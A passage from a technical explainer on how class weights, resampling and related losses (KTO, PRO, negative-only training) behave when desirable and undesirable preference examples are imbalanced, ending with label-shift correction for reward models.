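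| Desirable share, original data | Desirable share, thinned data | KTO, equal weights | KTO, λ_D = 13.33 | Cross-entropy, equal weights | Cross-entropy, λ_D = 13.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% | down | down | −3.69 | −1.10 |
| 45% | 7.6% | down | up | −2.50 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 13.0% | down | up | −1.90 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 47.4% | down | up | −0.11 | 2.48 |
| 95% | 65.5% | up | up | 0.64 | 3.23 |

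Without the weights, KTO would train the model to avoid a response that was labeled good 90% of the time in the original data. This is the best argument for correcting the counts when examples are missing at random. The exact ratio within the recommended range matters less. With λ_D = 10, the threshold on the original data is 50%, and an effective ratio of 3/2 would lower it only to 40%.

Cross-entropy leaves the borderline response in the 45% row almost exactly at the reference point, while KTO keeps pushing it up, though more and more weakly. A small change in the weights can move many such responses from one side of that point to the other.

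### Better than average, or good?

When the effective ratio is 1, the threshold equals the share of desirable examples in the training set. Training then makes a response more likely if it is labeled desirable more often than the dataset average, and less likely otherwise. The effect on live traffic depends on why the dataset has unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples.

The two services that each collected 4,000 thumbs up and 6,000 thumbs down both need λ_D = 1.5 to balance the counts. At the service where 80% of responses are good, users rate 0.5% of good responses and 3% of bad ones. For every 1,000 answers of a type that is good 75% of the time, they leave 3.75 thumbs up and 7.5 thumbs down. Weighting raises the 3.75 to about 5.6, which is still less than 7.5, so KTO pushes this type of answer down. At the service where 40% of responses are good, users rate 1% of all responses.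 For every 1,000 answers of a type that is good only 45% of the time, they leave 4.5 thumbs up and 5.5 thumbs down. Weighting raises the 4.5 to 6.75, so KTO pushes this type of answer up.

In general, if g is the chance that a type of answer is good, and a and b are the labelling rates of good and bad responses, KTO raises it when

g × a × λ_D > (1 − g) × b × λ_U

Balancing the counts cancels the labelling rates, so the threshold for g becomes the share of good responses in live traffic, which is 80% at one service and 40% at the other. This may be the right standard for a team that wants steady improvement. But a good model then learns to avoid some answers that are usually fine, and a poor model learns to favour some that usually fail.

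The ratio λ_D / λ_U should equal b / a to raise every type of answer that is good more often than not. This ratio is 6 at the first service and 1 at the second, giving effective ratios of 4 and 0.67, both outside the recommended range. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that weights could correct for a mismatch between the data and the feedback one wants, but leave this to future work. The calculation also requires the labelling rates from an audit.

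### Discarding 90% of the good examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the rule on Llama-7B by randomly discarding increasing fractions of the desirable examples, keeping all the undesirable ones, and adjusting the weights to match. When they discarded 90% of the desirable examples, they used λ_D = 13.33 and λ_U = 1, and the resulting model did at least as well as one trained with DPO on all the comparisons.

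The result is encouraging for anyone with ten bad examples for every good one, but the baseline was easy to beat. In the same paper, preference training of any kind added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters, and KTO beat DPO on Llama-7B even with the full data. The comparison with DPO also doesn't show how much the class weights contributed, which would require comparing KTO with and without them at the same class ratio.

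Random discarding is also less harmful than most real imbalance, because the remaining 10% had the same mix of prompts and the same quality as the discarded 90%. In live feedback, the few good examples may come from a handful of enthusiastic users or one type of request, and a large weight multiplies the influence of whatever those examples have in common. If half of the 200 passing database queries count rows in a single table, λ_D = 10 gives those 100 queries as much weight as 1,000 of the failures.

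### Trying different weights on balanced data

In a second experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues fixed λ_U at 1 and varied λ_D. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on UltraFeedback comparisons, each split into one desirable and one undesirable example. The counts were therefore equal, and λ_D was also the effective ratio.

| λ_D | GSM8K (school mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | HumanEval (programming) |
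|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 30.1 |
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

Equal weights did best on mathematics and reasoning. Compared with equal weights, setting λ_D to 2 lowered the GSM8K score by 10.5 points, and setting it to 0.5 lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 22.1 points, far below its level before training. Even λ_D = 1.33, the top of the recommended range, lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 7.2 points, slightly below its level before training. These results agree with the finding that 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback, and they are a good reason to try 1:1 before 4:3.

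Small differences in the table mean little. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 problems. The margin of error for a score near 50% would then be about seven points either way, so the results for 0.75, 1 and 1.33 are indistinguishable. HumanEval has 164 problems, and its highest score is only about three problems above the score at equal weights.

The best weight also depends on the rest of the loss and the type of model, so a weight tuned for one setup is a poor guide to the best weight for another. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the reference model to save memory, they used λ_D = 1.75 and found that moving to 1.5 or 2 lowered the scores on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard by several points. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to text-to-image models, draws a fixed share of each batch from each class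 and reports the best results with 80% desirable images. With equal class weights, that is an effective ratio of 4, which favours desirable examples even more.

### Removing good examples compared with removing bad ones

Holding the effective ratio at 1 makes it possible to test whether losing desirable or undesirable examples hurts a model more. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* with LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Its exact response probabilities take too much computation to calculate, so they used an estimate in the KTO loss. They trained on about 13,500 examples for one epoch, removed varying amounts of one class or the other, and set λ_D × n_D equal to λ_U × n_U each time.

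More data of either class helped, but losing desirable examples hurt performance much more than losing undesirable ones. Jindal and colleagues see this difference as consistent with KTO working better when desirable examples are weighted slightly more heavily. With all the data, the trained model beat the original in 65.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, counting ties as half a win.

The quality of the undesirable examples is another possible explanation. On held-out prompts from the same dataset, the judge preferred responses marked undesirable to the original model's responses 47.3% of the time, and preferred those marked desirable 70.1% of the time. The undesirable responses were thus about as good as what the model already wrote. Training the model away from them removes few real failures, while the desirable examples show it clearly better responses. If the undesirable examples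 had been insults or broken code, losing them might have done more harm.

The experiment shows that weights cannot replace missing examples. Results got worse as the desirable class shrank, even though its total weight stayed the same. A weight of 10 makes one desirable example count ten times, but it doesn't give the model any new examples to learn from.

### How the reference point upsets the balance

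Giving the two classes equal total weight balances them only at the start of training. As training separates the classes, each example's effect on the model also depends on its distance from the reference point, which the class ratio influences.

The effect is easiest to see in the LLaDA experiment, where the reference point is the average implied reward of the examples in the batch. Suppose training has raised the desirable examples to r = 15 and lowered the undesirable ones to r = −15. With equal numbers, the average is 0 and both classes are 15 units from it. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, the average is −12.3, so the desirable examples are 27.3 units from the reference point and the undesirable ones are 2.7 units from it. At β = 0.1, the push on a desirable example is less than a quarter as strong as that on an undesirable one, before weighting. Setting λ_D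 = 10 gives the two classes equal total weight, but the total push from the undesirable class is still more than four times as strong.

The same thing happens in reverse when undesirable examples are rare, so this can't explain why losing desirable examples did more damage. It does mean the effective ratio describes the balance less accurately as training goes on. The reference point matters too, since removing it lowered the win rate in the LLaDA experiments by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points, depending on the other settings.

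Standard KTO does not use the class weights to estimate the reference point, so a batch of mostly undesirable responses can still pull the estimate down to its minimum of zero. BCO is less vulnerable to this because its midpoint counts both classes equally. Hugging Face's current KTO trainer also offers the "apo_zero_unpaired" loss, which does not need a reference point estimate. Hugging Face recommends this loss when the desirable responses are better than the model's usual output.

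### Weighting examples or repeating them

Instead of giving each of the 200 passing queries a weight of 10, one could resample, showing each query ten times per epoch. On average, this gives the same total gradient at the start of training. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, explain why the two methods can still lead to different results when a model trains on small random batches. They found that resampling did better in regression, classification and off-policy prediction (estimating how well one strategy would do from data gathered under another). They did not study KTO, but there are several reasons to expect a difference there too.

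Small batches often contain no desirable examples. With a class ratio of 1:10, a batch of 4 has none 68% of the time, and a batch of 16 has none 22% of the time. Some updates therefore only make responses less likely, while in occasional others one example has a weight of 10 or more. In a batch of 16, the total weight of the desirable examples averages 14.5 with a standard deviation of 11.5. If resampling draws both classes with equal probability, the average is 8 and the standard deviation is 2. Fixing the number of examples from each class in every batch removes this variation.

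Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, can make this worse by lowering the effective ratio below the one the user set. It shrinks any update larger than a set limit, and it was on by default in Hugging Face's version 0.15. Updates containing a heavily weighted example are the most likely to exceed the limit, and when they do, clipping cancels part of the added weight.

Large weights also make it easier to overshoot than resampling does, because KTO's repeated updates to an example weaken as its implied reward moves further from the reference point. Suppose one unweighted update raises a desirable example's implied reward by 3 when it starts at the reference point. A single update with a weight of 10 raises it by 30, while ten separate unweighted updates raise it by about 21 (with β = 0.1 and a fixed reference point).

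But resampling changes the batch, and therefore the reference point. With equal numbers of each class, the average in the LLaDA example returns to 0, and the two classes again push equally. For standard KTO, half of the mismatched responses are now desirable, so the estimate is less likely to fall below zero. This may be an advantage, but because the reference point differs, results from weighted and resampled runs are not directly comparable, even at the same effective ratio.

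When examples are repeated, two copies can land next to each other in a batch. KTO then pairs the prompt with its own response when estimating the reference point, which the mismatching is meant to prevent. This is rare with 200 good examples, but with 20, drawing half of every batch of 8 from them would produce such a pair in roughly one batch in ten. Keeping copies of the same example in different batches avoids the problem.

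Neither method adds information; both only increase the influence of the same 200 queries on training. The remaining option is to discard 1,800 of the failures. This makes training faster and needs no weights, but it throws away correct labels, and the LLaDA model did better with more examples of either class.

For small batches, the evidence slightly favours resampling, provided that nobody also applies the weights for the original counts. The n_D and n_U in the formula must be the counts after resampling. If someone repeats each good query ten times and also sets λ_D = 10, the effective ratio is 10. On a balanced dataset, KTO would then raise the probability of any response with more than 9% good labels.

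The order of the examples also matters, because Hugging Face's current trainer reads them in sequence whenever the loss needs the mismatched pairs. If a file lists all the good examples before the bad ones, most batches will contain mostly one class, whatever the overall class ratio, so the file needs to be shuffled first. The manual recommends a total batch size between 16 and 128. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, the upper part of that range is safer, since a total batch of 64 has only a 0.2% chance of containing no desirable examples.

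### Whether the weights keep their effect

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights influenced deep networks early in training on ordinary classification tasks, but that the influence faded over successive epochs if the network could classify all its training data correctly. L2 regularization, which penalises large parameters, or batch normalization restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

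When every example is unique, a network that can separate the good examples from the bad ones can reduce the loss on all of them at once. The class weights affect which examples it fits first, but fitting one class well doesn't require fitting the other worse.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) replied in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* with a theory of when weights matter, based on which of many possible solutions gradient descent tends to find. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports their result that the weights still affect performance on new data when training stops after a finite number of steps. The weights do this through the margin (the distance between the examples and the decision boundary) and by making the training data more like the data the model is used on.

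Preference fine-tuning usually stops early. The UltraFeedback and LLaDA experiments both used one epoch, and the weights still had an effect by then on UltraFeedback, where different values of λ_D gave very different results. The weights are more likely to lose their effect on small datasets, for which Hugging Face suggests more epochs rather than a learning rate above 5 × 10⁻⁶. A model that sees 200 good queries and 2,000 bad ones twenty times may well fit every label, and λ_D = 5 and λ_D = 10 could then give similar results.

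When the same kind of response has both good and bad labels, training cannot satisfy all of them. The threshold continues to apply, and the weights determine whether training makes that kind of response more or less likely. The weights are therefore likely to have the most lasting influence on disputed responses, such as refusals that some users like and others don't. The trainer logs the average implied reward of each class, so comparing two runs with different weights shows whether the gap between the runs closes over time. Averages can hide changes in disputed responses, so a few of those are worth tracking separately.

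### Reversing the weights to prevent toxicity

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest one exception to their rule. They say an effective ratio below 1 may work better when avoiding harm matters more than producing the best answer, as in toxicity prevention. They expect it to help most when the desirable examples come from comparisons between two toxic responses, because the preferred response is then only the less toxic one.

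*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues more generally for weighting undesirable examples more heavily. It claims that a bad label firmly excludes a region of possible responses, while a good label only weakly indicates one of countless acceptable ones. On this view, KTO's separate weights for the two classes reflect a difference in how informative the two kinds of label are.

The argument doesn't account for how common each label is. By the standard measure, a label carries more information the less likely it is. If 9% of database queries pass, a pass carries about 3.5 bits and a failure about 0.14. If 95% of a travel assistant's answers are good, a bad label carries 4.3 bits and a good one 0.07. Bad labels are therefore more informative only when bad responses are less common than good ones. An undesirable label also lowers the probability of only one response by itself, and excluding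 a whole region depends on the model generalising correctly from it. KTO's defaults weight the two classes equally, and the recommended range favours desirable examples.

The threshold shows what reversing the weights would do. Suppose mild insults appear in 12% of winning responses and 10% of losing ones, perhaps because raters found them funny. In a balanced dataset, 55% of the insulting responses then have a desirable label. If the model treats these responses alike, training with equal weights raises their probability. Setting λ_D = 0.5 raises the threshold to 67%, so training lowers their probability instead, as the advice intends.

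With the higher threshold, the model also learns to avoid any harmless style or subject whose share of desirable labels is between 50% and 67%. Blunt but accurate medical answers and direct answers to questions about drugs might fall in that range. The probability they lose may go to refusals or vague answers, if those were already likely.

Reversing the weights is also a weak remedy for toxic winners. If a toxic response won its comparison and nothing similar appears among the undesirable examples, KTO with λ_D = 0.5 still makes that response more likely, though only half as strongly. Someone who knows that the winners include toxic responses can fix the data directly by relabeling or removing them.

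Ethayarajh and colleagues report no toxicity experiment with reversed weights. Their UltraFeedback results show that other abilities may suffer, since λ_D = 0.5 badly damaged reasoning, though 0.75 did little harm. The LLaDA results don't support the advice either, but they concern general response quality and the removal of examples, with the effective ratio always at 1.

The advice is therefore plausible, but these experiments did not test it. A cautious trial would first clean the desirable examples, then compare effective ratios of 1 and 0.75 on the same data. It should count both toxic answers and unnecessary refusals, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on toxicity alone.

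## Training when one class is almost missing

Class weights can balance 200 passing database queries against 2,000 failures. They help much less when there is only one desirable example for every hundred undesirable ones, or no desirable examples at all. How badly this affects training depends on which class is scarce or missing.

Training on only desirable examples is easier than training on only undesirable ones, because it closely resembles supervised fine-tuning, the standard way of making example responses more likely. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO only desirable examples and set β to 0.01, the model averaged 29.6 across six benchmarks, compared with 29.7 for supervised fine-tuning. Such a dataset has no examples of what to avoid, but it does have examples of what to write, which a dataset of only undesirable examples lacks.

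### Where the probability goes among five answers

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the model has only five possible answers. A rater marks "twelve minutes" as undesirable, and training lowers its probability from 40% to 10%. The table shows two ways the other answers might share the freed probability. Its last column shows what happens if a desirable label raises the right answer by the same 30 percentage points instead. (The numbers are invented and rounded.)

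| Answer | Before | "Twelve" lowered, the rest scaled equally | "Twelve" lowered by one large step on the raw scores | "Six" raised instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve minutes (wrong) | 40% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Ten minutes (wrong) | 30% | 45% | 52% | 19% |
| Six minutes (right) | 20% | 30% | 28% | 50% |
| A refusal | 8% | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| Garbled text | 2% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

The undesirable label makes the right answer more likely, but a different wrong answer is now the most likely. The desirable label makes the right answer the most likely and lowers the probability of both wrong ones, including "ten minutes", which nobody labelled.

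If "ten minutes" were labelled undesirable and training lowered it to 10% as well, the right answer would rise to 53%, the refusal to 21% and the garbled text to 5%. Ruling out bad answers this way works with five possible answers, but a real model can write far more responses, most of them bad, and no dataset can label them all. The reference model already gives most nonsense a very low probability, so a good method for one-sided data should keep the unlabelled responses in roughly the same proportions to one another.

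### A loss that covers unseen responses

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, designed PRO, a loss with this property. They started from a fault in DPO, whose loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. A model can therefore lower the probability of both without increasing the loss, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset.

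To locate the fault, they considered an ideal version of DPO that averages over every possible pair of responses. They proved that its loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms:

label term: −β × average of s(y) log π(y|x)

regularizer: ½ × average of D( βr(x, y₁) − βr(x, y₂) )

Here s(y) is the chance that response y beats a randomly drawn one, minus one half. It is positive for responses that are better than average and negative for worse ones. The regularizer takes two responses at a time and penalises any gap d between their scaled implied rewards:

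D(d) = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d) − log 2

This is zero when the two rewards are equal and grows as they move apart. (It is the KL divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability σ(d).)

The label term handles each response separately, so it works without pairs. A thumbs-up can count as s = ½ and a thumbs-down as s = −½. The regularizer uses no labels, so it can include responses nobody has judged. Ordinary DPO applies it only to the two labelled responses, so it does not penalize lowering the probability of both. When the regularizer covers every response, it penalizes lowering the labelled ones relative to the rest. Guo and colleagues proved that, at the optimum, all unlabelled responses then change by the same factor, while responses with positive s change by a larger factor and those with negative s by a smaller one. The column of the egg table that scales the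 rest equally follows this pattern, with a factor of 1.5.

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so Guo and colleagues group all the unseen ones into a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no extra computation. In the egg example, the four unlabelled answers would become one item that rises from 60% to 90%. The regularizer controls that total but not how it is divided among the four answers, so in principle the whole 90% could go to garbled text. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor risk, because the total is fixed and nearly all unseen responses start extremely unlikely.

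In practice, the hyper response hardly matters. Any particular paragraph of text has a minute probability, so the hyper response has a probability of almost 1 under both models and an implied reward of almost 0. Guo and colleagues set that reward to exactly 0 in all their reported experiments. Leaving out constants, the loss for one labelled response becomes

PRO loss = −βs log π(y|x) + α × D( βr(x, y) )

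The regularizer pulls the probability of each labelled response back towards its value under the reference model, and α sets the strength of that pull. KTO has no equivalent for individual examples. It keeps pushing down the probability of an undesirable response, though more weakly as that probability falls further below its reference value.

### Discarding 99% of one class

Guo and colleagues tested PRO and KTO on Pythia-6.9B, an open model, using Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 comparisons. They split each comparison into a desirable and an undesirable example and discarded 99% of one class, leaving about 1,700 examples of it and 170,000 of the other. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to measure how often the trained model's responses beat the dataset's preferred ones.

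| Data kept | KTO | PRO, α = 2.5 | PRO, α = 10 | PRO, α = 17.5 | PRO, α = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of desirable, all undesirable | 22.56% | 5.57% | 35.24% | 57.21% | 52.02% |
| 1% of undesirable, all desirable | 48.33% | 48.87% | 50.64% | 47.83% | 47.94% |

Losing the undesirable examples did little damage, but losing the desirable ones at the default settings made both models repeat themselves and produce meaningless text. Raising β to ten and then a hundred times its original value did not fix this, but raising α in PRO did.

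A higher α limits how far training can lower a response's probability. The label pushes the response down with constant strength, and the regularizer's opposing pull grows until the two balance. With s = −½ and β = 0.003, the value that had worked best for PRO on the full data, they balance at r = −282 when α is 2.5 and at r = −38 when α is 17.5. For a response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), this means training can make each token about 17 times less likely on average when α is 2.5, but can reduce its probability by only about a third when α is 17.5.

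Raising β would also bring the balance point closer to zero if every response moved independently. But responses share the model's parameters, so thousands of undesirable examples can together push the same words down well past the balance point. There, only the maximum strength of the pull matters, and relative to the label's push, that maximum equals α for any β. Guo and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why only α helped.

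The best result with 1% of the desirable examples beat PRO's 53.37% on the full data. This is weak evidence that discarding data helped, since the full-data run used α = 2.5 and might also have improved with a higher value. But α matters a great deal, so anyone using PRO on one-sided data should try several values.

The win rate near 48% with only 1,700 undesirable examples shows that training was stable, but not whether the model learned to avoid anything from those examples.

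### Why KTO survived a 90% discard but not a 99% one

KTO had matched DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples. According to the appendices of the PRO paper, Guo and colleagues multiplied the loss on the rare class to give an effective ratio of 1:1 for both KTO and PRO, so missing class weights don't explain KTO's failure at 99%. Their experiment differed from Ethayarajh and colleagues' in several other ways. The last row of the table assumes that examples arrive in random order.

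| | 90% discarded | 99% discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-7B | Pythia-6.9B |
| Comparison data | Stanford Human Preferences, HH and OpenAssistant | HH |
| Effective ratio | 4:3 | 1:1 |
| Weight on each desirable example | 13.33 | About 100 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.03, then 10 and 100 times higher |
| Batch size | 32 | 64 |
| Batches with no desirable example | 5% | 53% |

The effective ratios differ only slightly, and both are within the recommended range, but the batches differ much more. In the 99% experiment, more than half of the updates only made responses less likely, and most of the others used a single desirable example with a weight of 100.

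KTO may have made this worse because its push on a desirable response fades as the response falls further below the reference point. Even with the full HH data, KTO's responses grew from 113.6 to 235.6 in average length during training, and its win rate fell by 6.64%. Guo and colleagues suspect that earlier updates had already lowered the probability of desirable responses that came up late in training, leaving them too far below the reference point for KTO to raise them again. With 99% of the desirable examples removed, many more downward updates come between one desirable example and the next. At β = 0.03, a desirable response 200 units below the reference point gets 1% of the full push, which cancels out a weight of 100. A higher β makes the push fade sooner, which would explain why raising β did not fix the problem.

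This can't be the whole explanation, because the label's push in PRO doesn't fade and PRO did even worse at α = 2.5. The choice of model may matter too. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO alone beat DPO alone on Llama models, but there was no significant difference on Pythia models.

Guo and colleagues had also fine-tuned Pythia on HH's preferred responses before the test, so the model had probably seen most of the desirable examples they later discarded. Someone whose data was one-sided from the start would not have that advantage. But a model that has already learned the desirable responses has little more to gain from the few that remain, so the undesirable ones may dominate training.

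Neither paper tried both discard rates on the same model and data, so we don't know where between 90% and 99% KTO starts to fail, or whether Llama-7B would also have failed at 99%. Repeating the Pythia experiment with 90% and 95% discarded would answer much of this. Until someone does, the 90% result is not good evidence that class weights are enough for more extreme ratios.

### Methods that need only undesirable examples

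Two earlier methods, both from 2024, can do without desirable examples altogether. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, aim for a model that keeps each of the reference model's responses in proportion to its chance of being good:

target(y) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × P(good | x, y)

With only desirable examples, training towards this target is the same as making those examples more likely. To use undesirable ones, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace P(good) with 1 − P(bad). The quantity to maximise then becomes

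−[average of log π(y|x) over the undesirable examples] − k × KL( π_ref ‖ π )

The first part lowers the probability of bad responses, and the second penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. (The paper calls the constant β, but k avoids confusion with the β used elsewhere.)

The egg example shows why the penalty is necessary. With "twelve minutes" as the only undesirable example, k = 3 gives exactly the column that scales the rest equally: 10%, 45%, 30%, 12% and 3%. If k is below 2.5, the objective has no maximum, so training has no definite stopping point. The model can always improve its score by pushing "twelve minutes" closer to zero.

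The minimum k is one divided by the answer's original probability, so it rises sharply for unlikely answers. If the garbled text were the only undesirable example, k would have to exceed 50. Abdolmaleki and colleagues assume that the examples come from the reference model, so very unlikely responses are rare. Undesirable examples from a different system may break that assumption. In their setting, they report stable learning from negative feedback alone. They found the penalty necessary for undesirable examples but not for desirable ones.

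Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, chose not to use the desirable examples they had. In HH, they found that preferred responses were often barely less harmful than rejected ones, and some were toxic. Simply dropping the preferred response from DPO leaves a loss that keeps falling as the rejected response becomes less likely. They warn that this leads to "catastrophic unlearning", in which the model loses its general abilities.

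Distributional Dispreference Optimization, a method from Duan and colleagues, replaces the missing preferred response with several that the model generates during training. The loss compares the average implied reward of these responses with that of the undesirable one. Averaging limits the damage from any one bad generated response. They trained Alpaca, a model based on Llama, on undesirable responses to about 14,000 prompts. They report that its responses were less harmful and more informative than those from strong existing methods, with comparable overall quality.

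In the same experiments, training on the preferred responses alone reduced Alpaca's harmfulness score from 1.36 to −0.35, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 38.6 to 33.2.

The method works only if the model's own responses are usually better than the undesirable ones. That is plausible for safety, where a capable model can often answer harmlessly, and Duan and colleagues made it more likely by adding moral instructions to some of the prompts. The method would be a poor fit for the model that writes database queries, because about nine in ten of its queries fail, so most of the replacements for the missing good examples would fail too.

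### Learning from wrong answers as the model produces them

More recent work on reasoning seems to contradict the Pythia result, since training on wrong answers alone can work very well. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write eight solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. A program checked the final answers, and the model trained on the results before writing new solutions. One version used only the wrong solutions, and another used only the right ones.

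| Solutions used in training | Success on MATH with one attempt | At least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with a standard algorithm (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with right ones weighted at 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% |

A model trained only on wrong solutions scored within a point of one trained on both right and wrong solutions, and its solutions stayed varied. Training only on right solutions reduced the number of approaches the model used, which made some problems harder to solve even with 256 attempts.

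The result probably differs from Pythia's because the undesirable examples came from the current model. After training lowers "twelve minutes" to 10% in the egg example, the model says "ten minutes" 45% of the time. The checker marks those answers wrong, and the next updates lower them too. Each new round of labels covers the wrong answers that the last update made more likely, including garbled text if that becomes common. In a fixed dataset, the only undesirable label is still the one on "twelve minutes".

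Sampling answers from the model also limits how often training penalizes the same mistake. The model produces an answer with a probability of 0.1% about once in a thousand attempts, whereas a fixed dataset includes it in every epoch, however unlikely it has become. Zhu and colleagues point out that with sampling, updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of sampling. Mathematics problems have checkable answers, while many of HH's rejected responses are acceptable, and nobody trained the same model on a fixed set of the same wrong solutions. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) offers some related evidence. There, the model writes instructions meant to expose flaws in its own reasoning and learns to avoid the reasoning they produce. The training signal was most stable and effective when the model wrote new instructions during training.

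### When wrong answers are not enough

Training on wrong answers is much more effective when the model already gives right ones fairly often. If training halved the ratio of wrong answers to right ones, a success rate of 63.2% would rise to 77%, but a success rate of 1.5% would rise only to 3%.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found this pattern with Qwen2.5-7B. Training on wrong answers alone raised its score on the mathematics test MATH500 from 40.8% to 68.7%, close to the 71.0% from training on both right and wrong answers. On the logic puzzles of SynLogic, wrong answers alone gave no improvement over the starting score of 1.5%, while right answers alone raised it to 24.8% and both together to 42.6%. Llama-3.1-8B also learned nothing on SynLogic from wrong answers alone.

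Even on mathematics, Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of updates on wrong answers only. Including right answers with a weight of 0.1 prevented the decline. At the success rates in their table, that weight gives an effective ratio of only about 0.17 at the start and 0.33 at the end, well below the minimum of 1 recommended for KTO. A small amount of positive feedback may be enough when the negative examples are fresh and correctly labelled. The range recommended for KTO comes from fixed datasets and may not apply to training on fresh examples.

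The quality of the wrong answers matters too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write coherently reasoned solutions that reach a wrong conclusion. In experiments on three models and seven benchmarks, these plausible mistakes worked better than every other kind of negative example tested. Simpler ways of choosing negatives often did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

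A solution that ends in a wrong answer can also contain a lot of good reasoning. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 19,000 long solutions that ended in wrong answers. The resulting model outperformed Qwen's instruction-tuned version by 31.67% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, though it trailed a model trained on right answers by 5–10% across benchmarks. Marking such a solution as undesirable makes its useful steps less likely along with its mistakes.

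When desirable examples are scarce, the easiest remedy is often to collect more of them. A program that checks answers for errors can also identify the correct ones. If 9% of the database queries pass, generating 20,000 more would yield about 1,800 new passing queries, which would help more than giving the original 200 a weight of 10. If the model almost never succeeds, people or a stronger model will have to write some good examples.

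## Correcting a reward model after the class ratio has been changed

The methods so far train the language model directly on labelled responses. Many developers first train a reward model, a separate classifier that predicts whether a response is good, and use its scores to train the language model, choose among its responses or filter data. When good examples are rare, developers often raise their share of the reward model's training set so that it has enough to learn from. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's responses received a Love reaction, but in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised the share to 10% in the training data. This makes the reward model's probabilities far too high for live traffic, but subtracting a constant from their log-odds can correct them if only the class ratio has changed.

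### Label shift

Label shift is a change in the class prior while the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates it with pneumonia. During an outbreak, more patients have the disease, but it looks the same on an X-ray as before. A classifier trained before the outbreak therefore underestimates the risk in ambiguous cases. Similarly, a reward model trained on balanced data underrates a travel assistant's borderline answers.

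Random resampling within each class produces this kind of shift. For example, keeping every response that got a Love reaction and a random 1 in 111 of the rest can raise the share with a Love reaction from 0.1% to 10%. This leaves fewer responses without a Love reaction, but they are still typical of that class.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Write x for a prompt and its response, and p for the class prior. Then:

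odds that x is good = [ P(x | good) / P(x | bad) ] × [ p / (1 − p) ]

Under label shift, the first factor stays the same and only the second changes. The logit of a probability q is its log-odds, log[q / (1 − q)]. Taking logs, and replacing the training prior with the live one, gives:

corrected logit = training logit − logit(p_train) + logit(p_live)

For the Love reactions, logit(0.10) is −2.20 and logit(0.001) is −6.91, so the correction subtracts 4.71 from every logit, which divides the odds by 111.

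| Score from the reward model | Probability of a Love reaction in live use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 47% |

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the same correction for any number of classes. They multiply each class's probability by its new prior divided by its old one, then rescale the results so they add up to one.

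Class weights also change p_train. If 10% of the examples are good and each has a weight of 9, it is 50%.

### Where the correction matters

Resampling changes the probability that a fixed threshold corresponds to. Keeping every response that scores above 50% would include some with less than a 1% chance of getting a Love reaction. A response needs a score of 99.1% to have a real chance of 50%. A rule that keeps the top 5% of responses selects the same ones with or without the correction.

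Predicted rates also need correcting. The baseline model that Han and colleagues tested had an average score of 2.21%, about 22 times the live rate of Love reactions. Each score should be corrected before averaging, because the same raw average can correspond to very different live rates. If every response scored 2.2%, the predicted live rate would be 0.02%. If 98% of responses scored 0.4% and the other 2% scored 90%, the raw average would still be 2.2%, but the predicted live rate would be 0.15%.

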